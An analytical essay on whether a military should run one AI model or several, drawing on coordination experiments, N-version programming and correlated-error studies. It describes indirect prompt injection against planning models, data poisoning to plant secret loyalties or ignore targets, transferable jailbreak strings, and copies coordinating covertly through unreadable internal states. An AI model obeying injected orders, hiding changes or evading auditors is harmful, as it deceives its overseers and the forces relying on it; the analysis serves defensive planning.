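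In battle, this force has the problem of Ap Bac, even though its units have identical training. The state could reduce this problem by dividing authority according to the kind of order. B's artillery would accept A's request to fire on an enemy village but reject A's order to drive to the capital. Human armies can write such rules, but an officer has to remember them under fire and may bend them for a friend, whereas software could check every order against them. The arrangement depends on the check being reliable and secure, because anyone who can rewrite it controls both battalions.

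### One model, different instructions

A state could also run one model everywhere and give each unit different written instructions about whom to obey and what to refuse. Every unit still has the same parameters, so this is a single-model force.

Giving each battalion's AI different instructions offers some protection against an ambitious commander, because each set can name a different superior. It offers almost none against a secret loyalty, since Forethought warns of loyalties designed to survive later instructions and training. It also gives plotters a new target, because someone has to write the instructions, and a person with access to all of them could make every battalion obey him overnight.

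In a war, the state could use the same access to give all its units common instructions within hours, so this division is the easiest of these to undo. Saddam took years to loosen his control over the Republican Guard. A government that could loosen its precautions when an invasion began and restore them afterwards would lose less military effectiveness to them, but the start of a war would then be a good time to attempt a coup.

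### Two models in one machine

Davidson suggested to Filan that each robot have models from two companies, one that controls it and one that can shut it down. This doesn't fit any of the four kinds of division, because both models are in the same machine. The same model could control every unit, so the units would cooperate as well as copies of one model can, and a secretly loyal model would still face a check.

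If each model independently has a 5 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter, the chance that both are is 0.25 per cent. But either model can now stop the robot. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 9.75 per cent, so an outsider who only wants to paralyse the army is almost twice as likely to succeed as with one model. An honest but badly designed second model could also mistake an unusual attack for a coup and halt it in front of the enemy. A state could limit the damage by giving the second model a veto only in units near the capital, since a tank on a distant border is of little use to a plotter.

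## Whether different AI models cooperate worse than copies of one

Human armies can't tell us how often units running different models would misjudge their neighbours, because human soldiers are never copies of one another. Since late 2025, several groups of researchers have built teams of language models, and some have compared teams of copies with mixed teams. The tests are text games and puzzles, and how much mixing models hurts performance depends heavily on the kind of cooperation the game requires.

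### Why copies might cooperate more easily

Units that act together have to agree on many things that nobody spells out. A grid reference may give the distance east or the distance north first. "Cease fire at 9.20" may refer to the last shell fired or the last shell to land. Copies of one model got their habits from the same training, so they will tend to settle such points alike without discussing them. Models from different companies may settle them differently, even if each choice is sensible.

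A copy can also predict its partner easily, by working out what it would do in the partner's place. In the village attack, the artillery has to guess whether infantry who have lost their tanks will halt or press on. This method will probably give the right answer if both run the same model, but it may mislead if the infantry run another company's model, which may press on where the artillery's would halt.

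The method works only if the artillery's copy has the same information as the infantry's copy. Without a report of the flooded ditch, the artillery's copy will predict that the attack is on schedule, no matter how similar the two copies are.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, found some sign that copies of one model agree more easily than different models do. (Tim Davidson, the lead researcher, is not the Tom Davidson of Forethought's proposal.) They had pairs of models talk freely to agree on a route through a small maze, one move at a time. Each model could see only about half the squares. The odds of a disagreement were about 40 per cent lower between copies than between different models. Some models also did better with a partner from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gained nothing from working with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.1,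 but did well with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When copies did disagree, they were as likely as different models to be arguing about strategy or about what their terms meant.

### Zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner one has never practised with. The problem became prominent with AI agents that learned to play cooperative games such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints. Developers often trained an agent by having it play a huge number of games with copies of itself. The copies developed private codes (a hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card") and scored very well together. Agents from separate training runs had different codes and could fail badly as partners.

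In a simple coordination game, two players each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they win points only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 10 points and the tenth is worth 9. Agents that train only with their own copies will settle on one of the nine, say the fourth, and earn 10 points every time. Agents from another training run may have settled on the seventh, so a mixed pair earns nothing. Two strangers choosing at random among the nine would match one time in nine and earn about 1.1 points on average. With a stranger, the best choice is the 9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

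A 2020 training method called Other-Play is meant to teach agents to make this sort of choice. It randomises over a game's symmetries during training, as Yuan, Fang and colleagues explain in *Theory of Scene* (2026). In the lever game, that would mean shuffling the nine equal levers before each round, so that agents could not develop a private convention such as choosing "the fourth lever".

Companies train language models on much the same human writing, so the models share a language and many of its conventions. Yuan and colleagues cite research showing that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers. Mixing them should therefore harm cooperation less than mixing two Hanabi agents, though the language models still haven't practiced together.

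### Mixed teams in a survival game

The most direct comparison of mixed teams with teams of copies uses ALEM, a test introduced in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026). Three agents explore a computer-generated world, where they gather materials, make tools, trade, build and fight monsters. Each turn, an agent receives a text description of its surroundings, its last eight observations and actions, and any messages from its teammates. It then takes one action, and can also send its teammates a message and write a note to itself for later.

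An agent can do some of the jobs alone. Others require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same turn, or one agent to start something and another to finish it within a few turns. One agent is a warrior, one a forager and one a miner. On the hardest setting, a specialist always succeeds at its own work, and a teammate who tries it succeeds one time in ten. Each game changes which jobs need cooperation and how many agents they need, so a model can't rely on remembered patterns.

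Tessera and colleagues score each team by the percentage of the available reward it collects, with separate figures for base tasks (the ordinary work of the game), tasks that need coordination, and everything together. On the hardest setting, thirteen language models, each playing in a team of three copies, averaged about 6 per cent overall. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on coordination, with 17.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second on the base tasks, with 11.8 per cent, but scored only 4.2 per cent on coordination, so a model that works well alone may still cooperate badly.

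The researchers then tried six mixed teams on the hardest setting. As a baseline for each team, they averaged the scores its three models had earned in teams of their own copies. The baselines below are calculated from the published scores of those copy teams.

| Mixed team (warrior, forager, miner) | Coordination: average of copy teams | Coordination: mixed team | Change on base tasks | Change overall |
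|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 7.2 | 5.9 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 11.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 8.6 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

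Each of the six mixed teams did worse on coordination than its baseline, by an average of 3.3 points, or about a third of the average baseline of 9.6. Five of the six did better on the base tasks, and the average gain was 1.1 points. Overall, the mixed teams lost 0.8 points.

One mixed team combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with two versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of smaller open models. Gemini scored 17.5 on coordination with two copies of itself, and the Gemmas scored 9.5 and 8.8 with theirs. The three scores average 11.9. With Gemini as the warrior, the mixed team scored 5.0, lower than any of the three models scored with its own copies. When the researchers rotated the roles so that Gemini was the miner, the score rose to 8.6. So about half of the apparent loss from mixing came from giving each model the wrong role.

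A state could run the best model everywhere, so it would lose more by mixing models than the comparison with the three models' average shows. A team of Gemini copies scores 17.5, while the better arrangement of the mixed team scores 8.6. Of that 8.9-point gap, 5.6 points come from using two weaker models, which lowers the average to 11.9, and 3.3 come from combining them. If three companies had equally good models, the 5.6-point loss would disappear.

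### How much of the loss is arithmetic

Even the smaller part may not come from models misunderstanding each other. Suppose a strong agent does its part of any job 60 per cent of the time, and two weak agents each do theirs 20 per cent of the time, all independently. If a job needs all three, its chance of success is the product of their individual chances, but if any one of them can do the job, it fails only when all three fail.

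| | Three strong copies | Three weak copies | Average over the three models | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job that needs all three agents** | 21.6% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| **Job that any one agent can do** | 93.6% | 48.8% | 63.7% | 74.4% |

The mixed team does worse than the average when every agent must do its part, because one weak agent can cause failure, but better when one success is enough, because its strong agent can succeed alone. Tessera and colleagues count a task as done if any agent achieves it, and their mixed teams mostly show this pattern, with less coordination and more base work. Unequal ability alone could produce this pattern.

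By the same arithmetic, however, a mixed team should never coordinate worse than its weakest model does with its own copies. Three of the six teams did, but two of them fell short by half a point or less, too little to distinguish from luck with ten games per team. Only the team with Gemini as the warrior fell well short, scoring 5.0 against 8.8 for its weakest model's copies, and changing the roles removed nearly all of that gap. The researchers suggest that models from different sources may have to align their conventions, planning horizons or actions, and they treat the six teams as initial evidence. Coordination dropped consistently across the teams, but real incompatibility may account for only a small part of the drop.

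### Losing contact costs more than mixing

Tessera and colleagues also tested teams made up of copies of one model that couldn't send messages. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 (70 per cent) and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8 to 3.8 (57 per cent), while their scores on the base tasks barely changed. Mixing models that could still send messages lowered coordination scores by about a third.

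The two models used their messages mostly to say what to do together, who should do it and when. About 39 per cent of Gemini's messages proposed a shared target, 41 per cent gave a teammate something to do, and 36 per cent dealt with timing. Gemma did all three less often, and the gap was largest on timing, at 22 per cent. Infantry and artillery need the same kind of information, and a filter between two military networks could let it through. These results suggest that a state dividing its force would do better with different models on a shared network than with one model on separate networks. The game had no mixed team without messages, so it can't show whether the losses from mixing models and from cutting communication would add up.

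### What copies lose by working together

A single-model force would not cooperate perfectly either. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from seven providers 32 kinds of puzzle, nearly all easy enough for a single model with all the facts. They then split the facts between two copies of the same model, which had to talk to find the answer. On average, the pairs scored about 28 per cent lower than one copy working alone, and pairs of the weakest models scored roughly 50 per cent lower. In Davidson and colleagues' maze experiment, two copies likewise did worse than one working alone for almost all of the 32 models.

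The pairs failed because they communicated badly. Agents stated facts that neither had seen, did not ask for what they were missing, answered before putting the two halves together, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. When Sun and colleagues gave both halves to a single copy, it kept between 93 and 99 per cent of its score, so combining the facts was not the difficulty. The pairs lost most on spatial puzzles such as finding a route across a map, the puzzles most like moving troops.

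In one street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its own map and listed walls that didn't exist. Its partner, another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the route step by step but never questioned the list, so the invented walls shaped the route they agreed on. Shared training also doesn't guarantee that copies will use the same convention when either choice would be natural. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar mistake between two copies of Grok-3, a model from xAI, when one gave the row first and the other read the column first. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which look the same either way, so neither copy had an early sign of the mismatch.

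### Strong and weak partners

Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano, a small and weak model, with three much stronger ones. These pairs did better than the midpoint between their two members, unlike the mixed teams in ALEM. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the partner, the pair scored 0.73 out of 1, against 0.35 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.87 for Claude. (The paper describes those last two figures as scores for pairs of copies in one place and for single models in another, so the exact comparison is uncertain.)

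The tasks probably explain the difference between the two results. In a puzzle, the weak model mainly has to pass on its half of the facts, and the strong one can reason for both. In ALEM, agents often have to arrive at the same place and act in the same turn, and a strong agent can't do that for a weak one. A war involves both kinds of cooperation. Using a weak model on a scouting drone could do little harm if it reports positions to a stronger model that directs the guns, but using one in the tanks would hurt an assault more.

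The order in which partners speak can matter as much as which models are paired. In the mazes, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini got 77 per cent of the way to the goal on average when o3 spoke first, and 62 per cent when GPT-4.1 mini did. Two copies of o3 did better than the mixed pair in either order. When o3 spoke first, it defined a coordinate system, stated their starting position and asked for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini began with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead.

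The researchers then let o3 send only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took over, which substantially improved the result. Having o3 take over a conversation that two weak models had started helped less, and the longer they had talked, the less it helped. An armed force could apply this with little effort by having the better communicator open every exchange.

Among the other pairings in the maze experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Claude Sonnet 4 paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 did slightly better than each model in the pair did with its own copy, but the difference was within the margin of error.

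### When copies get in each other's way

Thinking alike is a disadvantage when partners need to do different things. Yuan and colleagues tested pairs of copies of the same model that could not send each other messages. Each pair had ten turns to take eight targets, and the two agents chose their targets simultaneously. Some targets counted only if exactly one agent chose them, as when two squads should clear separate houses. Others counted only if both agents chose them on the same turn.

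When the researchers removed all randomness from the models' answers, the copies never finished a set of targets they had to divide. Given the same scene, both chose the same obvious target, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Labeling one the leader and the other the follower did not help, because that did not settle which targets each should take.

Random choice only partly solves this. Suppose two copies draw from the same set of probabilities over eight targets. They do best if every target is equally likely, and then they choose different ones seven times in eight. If they succeed, six targets remain, then four, then two. The chance of getting through all four turns without a collision is

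7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Asking "what would I do?" also works badly when agents have to divide targets between them. When agents had to predict their partner's choice and respond to it, they predicted correctly more than 90 per cent of the time on targets they had to take together, but only about 30 per cent of the time on targets they had to divide. A copy that predicts its partner's move and then avoids it has to allow for its partner doing the same.

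Pairing different models often broke the deadlock. The researchers ran one agent on Qwen3.5-35B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other on Gemma 4 26B. When agents predicted their partner's moves, this mixed pair succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time, against 71.1 per cent for two copies of Qwen and 78.0 for two copies of Gemma. Under each of the six established reasoning methods the researchers tried, including this one, the mixed pair beat the average of the two copy pairs, by between 3 and 14 points. With a weaker partner, Qwen3.5-9B, the mixed pair beat the corresponding average under three methods, fell below it under two and matched it under one. Like ALEM's mixed teams, these pairs did worse with a weak member, but mixing two capable models was an advantage.

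In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers showed two copies of a model the same targets, listed in opposite orders. Without the copies trying to predict each other's choices, success on targets they had to divide rose from 41 to 95 per cent, because each started from a different end of the list. Success on targets they had to take together fell from 97 per cent to zero. The copies had been agreeing because they saw the same targets in the same order. Infantry beside a ditch and guns several kilometres behind them see different things, so identical models in those positions may lose much of their agreement unless they share what they see.

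### Common procedures and joint training

A state could give all its models the same rules for working together, much as human armies teach soldiers to repeat a grid reference back over the radio. Sun and colleagues added four rules to their copies' instructions. Each agent had to give the source of every figure, ask its partner one specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo the reasoning before accepting one. These rules recovered about 38 per cent of what the copies had lost by working together, with a margin of error of 14 points. The researchers did not test the rules on mixed pairs, though the failures the rules address also occurred in those pairs.

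Yuan and colleagues had more success with a rule for dividing work. Each agent first decides whether a target needs one agent or both. It then puts the targets in a natural order, such as that of the list, and takes the share that matches its label of leader or follower. With this rule, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. Qwen paired with Gemma succeeded in every game, and pairing it with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B gave 98.2 per cent. Mixing models therefore made little difference once both followed the same procedure. When copies saw the targets in different orders, success fell to about 80 per cent on scenes that contained both one-agent and two-agent targets.

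Davidson and colleagues doubt that fixed protocols are enough when systems from many organisations meet. They argue that no one can write a protocol in advance for every situation, or force other people's agents to follow it. An army can force its own models to follow a protocol, so only the first objection applies to it. When the standard messages don't cover something like the flooded ditch, the models would have to use ordinary language and guess what each other will do. Copies of one model should be better at this than different models.

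Joint training might teach models to handle the unexpected, but these four papers tested only models that had never trained together. The nearest evidence comes from game-playing agents that Tessera and colleagues trained inside ALEM as a comparison. On the hardest setting, their coordination score was 5.6 after 100 million steps of play and 17.6 after a billion, so training together can greatly improve coordination. But these agents learned the game together from scratch. Two finished models from rival companies might adapt to each other more slowly, or only for the situations they had practised.

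Joint training would also be hard to keep up to date. Three models form three pairs, but ten form 45, and each new version of a model may need fresh practice with all its partners. The training would also have to avoid making the models so alike that they share the same weaknesses, since the reason for having several is their independence. A model that practises with a partner until it can predict the partner's moves is less likely to pick up its faults than one trained on the partner's answers.

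### Copies that exchange internal states

Agents in these experiments exchanged either text or nothing. Copies of one model could in principle exchange their internal states, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from what it reads and uses to calculate its next words. Two copies have identical parameters, so a list of numbers from one means the same thing inside the other. An infantry copy could send the artillery copy its whole assessment of the situation, including uncertainties and partial plans that a short message would leave out.

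Another company's model could not use those numbers directly. Its lists may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same number will mean something else. Engineers could train a translator between two models, but they would need access to the internals of both, which rival companies may refuse, and they would need a new translator whenever either model changed. If exchanging these numbers proved much better than exchanging text, copies would have an advantage that no shared written procedure could give a mixed force.

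Sending a model's internal states would take far more data than sending text, though. Suppose a model keeps 100,000 numbers for each word or part of a word it reads, at two bytes per number. A report of 200 such pieces would take about one kilobyte as text and 40 megabytes as internal states. Two programs in the same data centre could easily exchange that much, but a drone on a jammed radio link probably could not. The state would also struggle to supervise the traffic. A filter can check a short standard message, but a human auditor can't read 40 megabytes of internal states, and a secretly loyal model could use them to coordinate with its copies. A government worried about coups would have a good reason to make even identical models communicate in plain text.

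### How far these games are from war

No one can convert a loss of 3.3 points in ALEM into casualties. The best team of copies collected only 17.5 per cent of the coordination reward, and the average model 6.9 per cent, so the comparisons are mostly between teams that cooperate badly. Military units would use models trained for their work, whereas the researchers mostly gave written rules to general-purpose language models. In these tests slow answers usually carried no penalty, and no intelligent enemy jammed messages, sent false ones or attacked at the boundary between two models. An enemy who learned where the boundary between two companies' models lay would probably attack there.

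The mixed teams had only two or three members, while a brigade might have hundreds of machines. Yuan and colleagues point out that if each agent independently picks the right shared target with probability p, a group of N succeeds with probability of about p^N. If p is 95 per cent, two agents succeed 90 per cent of the time and twenty succeed 36 per cent of the time. A small drop in how well partners agree could therefore greatly reduce a large force's chance of success, unless commanders divide it into small groups that depend little on each other.

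More capable models may lose less performance when they work together. Sun and colleagues found that the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, and on one family of puzzles two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than one copy alone. But GPT-5.4 coordinated poorly in ALEM, even though it was among the most capable models there. And if each company's models improve faster at working with their own copies than with other models, the gap between single-model and mixed forces could widen even as both get better.

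Commanders could also choose which units share a model. ALEM's mixed teams put a different model in every role, which is the hardest arrangement because all cooperation is then between different models. A state could instead use a single model throughout each force that, like Iraq's Republican Guard, has its own tanks, infantry and artillery. The units that need to time their actions most closely would then run copies of one model, and different models would mostly exchange plans and positions hours ahead. ALEM offers some support for this, since its models were better at handing over a job within a few turns than at acting in the same turn.

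## What a single model puts at risk in war

Splitting up a human army did nothing to help it fight, but mixing AI models might help a force that relies on them. Copies of one model share all its weaknesses, so an enemy who finds a weakness can use it against every unit that runs the model. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault or attack disables many units because they share a component. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that carried three copies of a system for safety and crashed because the same vibration affected all three.

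Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm and so make the same mistakes. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021 and showed that a shared algorithm can look best to each user but leave the group worse off than independent judges would. An army is better placed to avoid this than separate firms are, because one buyer chooses for every unit and can take the shared risk into account.

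### How one weakness reaches every unit

Soldiers fall for decoys, but one sentry may notice what another misses. A drone's recognition software labels a camera picture as, for example, "tank" or "lorry", and small, deliberate changes to the picture can alter the label. If a pattern painted on a tank's roof makes the software report a lorry, every drone with that software may fly past, at least in similar light and from a similar angle.

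Different software makes this harder. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) built three groups of programs that read handwritten digits, and counted how many different altered images an attacker needed to fool a given share of each group. Programs in the first group differed only in their random starting values, those in the second also differed in their training, and those in the third also differed in their basic design. When the attacker could change each image only slightly, fooling the third group took clearly more altered images.

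A language model reads its orders and its information as text, so an enemy can hide orders in the information. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose a planning model reads intercepted enemy radio traffic. The enemy could broadcast a message worded like an order from the model's own headquarters to record a bridge as destroyed and leave the change out of its summary. If the wording works once, the enemy can broadcast it along the whole front.

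Years before the war, an enemy could also plant material where companies collect training data, perhaps to teach a model to ignore a certain vehicle. Forethought names foreign adversaries among those who might give a model a secret loyalty. A second provider offers little protection if both companies collect the same websites. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also cite research in which models picked up traits from another model's outputs even though the traits were invisible in those outputs, so a company that trains on a rival's answers could give its own model the planted behavior.

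Copies of one model also tend to choose the same tactics. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists correlated strategies and blind spots among the dangers of building several agents on one model. An enemy who watches one tank company react to an ambush can guess how the others will react. An enemy who captures a machine with the model on board can practise against it as often as he likes. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, copies could usually predict which shared target the other would choose, and an opponent with a copy could make the same predictions. A state could tell its model to vary its choices at random, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which changing a model's randomness settings and instructions did little to vary the code it wrote.

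Finally, a provider can stop supplying the model because it goes bankrupt, objects to the war or falls out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. If the model runs in the company's data centres, every unit that depends on it could stop working at once. If the state holds its own copy, the units can keep using it, but the model gets no more fixes while the enemy keeps looking for new ways to attack it. A second provider helps more clearly with this danger than with the others, unless both companies have the same objection.

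### Total and partial defeat

Suppose that the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to defeat any given model during a war, and that defeating a model puts every unit using it out of action. A force can run one model everywhere or give half its units to each of two models.

If the two models fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If their failures are correlated, the chance is

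p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each model's chance of failing and ρ is the correlation, which runs from 0 for independent failures to 1 for models that always fail together. With a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 per cent.

| | One model | Two independent models | Two models, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole force fails** | 10% | 1% | 6.4% |
| **Exactly half fails** | 0% | 18% | 7.2% |
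| **No unit fails** | 90% | 81% | 86.4% |
| **Expected share of units lost** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Mixing models makes total defeat less likely and partial defeat more likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of units the state should expect to lose. It helps a state that can hold its border with half its force until it repairs the other half, but it hurts a state that needs more than half, because that state's chance of losing the war rises from 10 per cent to 19 per cent if the models fail independently, or to 13.6 per cent if their failures are correlated.

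The correlation also determines how much protection the second model gives once an enemy has defeated the first. If the models are independent, the enemy still has a 10 per cent chance of defeating the second. With a correlation of 0.6, that chance is 64 per cent.

### Programs written apart that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method works as well as its inventors hoped only if the versions fail independently.

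Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. The paper's statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together.

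The common faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so the shared mistakes came more from the problem itself than from the students' teachers. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be better than one.

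Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems writing the programs. They used three programming languages and 23 models from only five developers, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 test cases per million, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs confused the circle that passes through three points with the smallest circle that contains them.

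Using a different company's tools helped only a little. Among all pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs produced by the same coding tool (65 per cent) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs produced by different tools (55 per cent).

Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut average failures from 387 per million to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting could not remove the failures that two of the three programs shared.

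Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on 224 programming problems with twelve models. A vote among five programs written by different models raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30 per cent of that gain.

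An army that assigns different models to different units can't correct a model's errors by taking a vote. Each unit acts on its own model's output, so a tank will make its model's mistake even if the model in the next battalion would have got it right. Running three models in every tank would allow a vote, but it would take more computing power than small machines can carry, and the tank couldn't fire until all three had produced an output.

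### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors on a much larger scale, using the answers that hundreds of language models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

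Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, which is a reason to buy from several companies. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and basic design. An army will want the most accurate models, but mixing those seems to give the least protection against shared errors.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from rival companies, to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions that had already been settled. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Spiro's conclusion that the three were in effect a single oracle with some noise overstates the case, because the error was defined as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Two forecasters, one always answering 40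 per cent and the other always 60, would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any view of the world. The models are also old by now, and the 0.77 can't replace the 0.6 in the example above.

Kim and colleagues' comparison with random guessing has a milder version of this problem, because some wrong answers tend to tempt everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that how much agreement counts as excess depends on the baseline one chooses. If two models both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, they will agree more than chance predicts even if neither has influenced the other.

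A commander has no reason to care why two models failed on the same morning, and Knight and Leveson make the same point about programs in use. But the reason affects what a state can do about it. If fog makes a target hard for any model to recognise, a third company's model will not help, though a radar might. If the models share an error because they learned from the same data, the state could pay for separate data. This may not reduce accuracy, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

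### Attacks that work on several models

A model's accidental errors are an imperfect guide to how it will fail in war, because an enemy will look for failures he can cause. The best evidence on such attacks comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a public competition run with several AI companies and two government institutes. The 464 participants hid instructions in emails, code or web pages, trying to make a model do something harmful without telling the user. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

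The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. How well an attack transferred depended on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of attacks, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked on nine models in 21 of the 41 situations.

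*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for AI agents that use websites. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, while many attacks that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest one.

The competition figures may overstate how easily attacks transfer between models, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it to others. An attack that had worked on a model once also did not always work on it again. Copies of one model will therefore not all fail at the same moment when sent the same message, although an enemy could keep sending it.

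The earlier example put the chance that an enemy who has beaten one model can beat the other at 64 per cent, which is in the middle of the range for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. But the example assumed two equally robust models, and the competition's models differed greatly in robustness. Suppose instead that over a war the enemy has a 2 per cent chance of defeating the strong model and a 20 per cent chance of defeating the weak one, and that 65 per cent of the attacks that defeat the strong model also defeat the weak one.

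| | Strong model everywhere | Half strong, half weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole force fails** | 2% | 1.3% |
| **At least half fails** | 2% | 20.7% |
| **Expected share of units lost** | 2% | 11% |

Mixing models here would barely reduce the state's risk of total defeat, and the state would lose more than five times as many units on average. The case for mixing is therefore strong only if the state can get two models that are about equally robust.

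The number of separate attacks an enemy must find also matters. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured this for language models, using strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Their search needed 5.4 different strings on average to break all eight models in a group from five providers. Attacking a mixed force of that kind would take far more effort than attacking a single-model force, which one string could break, but less than attacking eight unrelated models.

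The number fell when the researchers trained all eight models further on text from the same model. Their search needed 4.1 strings after training on text from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 3.8 after more training on text from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, the number fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. These figures are upper limits, because a better search might find strings that break more models at once. Training on a stronger model's outputs is common, so models with different names and owners may be becoming more alike.

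Testing each model alone would largely miss this. After the training, breaking 85 per cent of a group of ten small models took 15 per cent fewer strings, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5 per cent. A state that mixes models for safety would have to test them as a set and repeat the test whenever a provider updates one.

### Whether one model is easier to defend

Supporters of a single model can argue that a state should choose the best one and devote all its resources to protecting it. The gap between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent in the competition is good evidence for this, since the choice of model mattered more than most of the benefits of mixing. Providers can also improve their models quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues tried previously successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16 per cent worked, compared with 45 per cent on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that drop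 may be because nobody had yet designed attacks for the newer model.

A state that uses one model can have all its testers work on it, but testing has limits. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that tests cannot show that software is reliable enough for uses where lives depend on it. To be 95 per cent sure that a program fails less than once in a billion uses, a tester needs about three billion uses without a failure. Language models are far less reliable than that, so their testers find many failures, but an enemy needs only one that they missed.

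Butler and Finelli also argued that experiments can't establish that separate versions fail independently at such low failure rates. This weakens the case for mixing too, because a state can't count on independence it has no way to measure. Knight and Leveson suspected that ordinary testing catches mistakes found in only one program but misses those that many programs share. If that holds for AI models, the weaknesses left after both models pass their tests will be more correlated than the ones testers removed.

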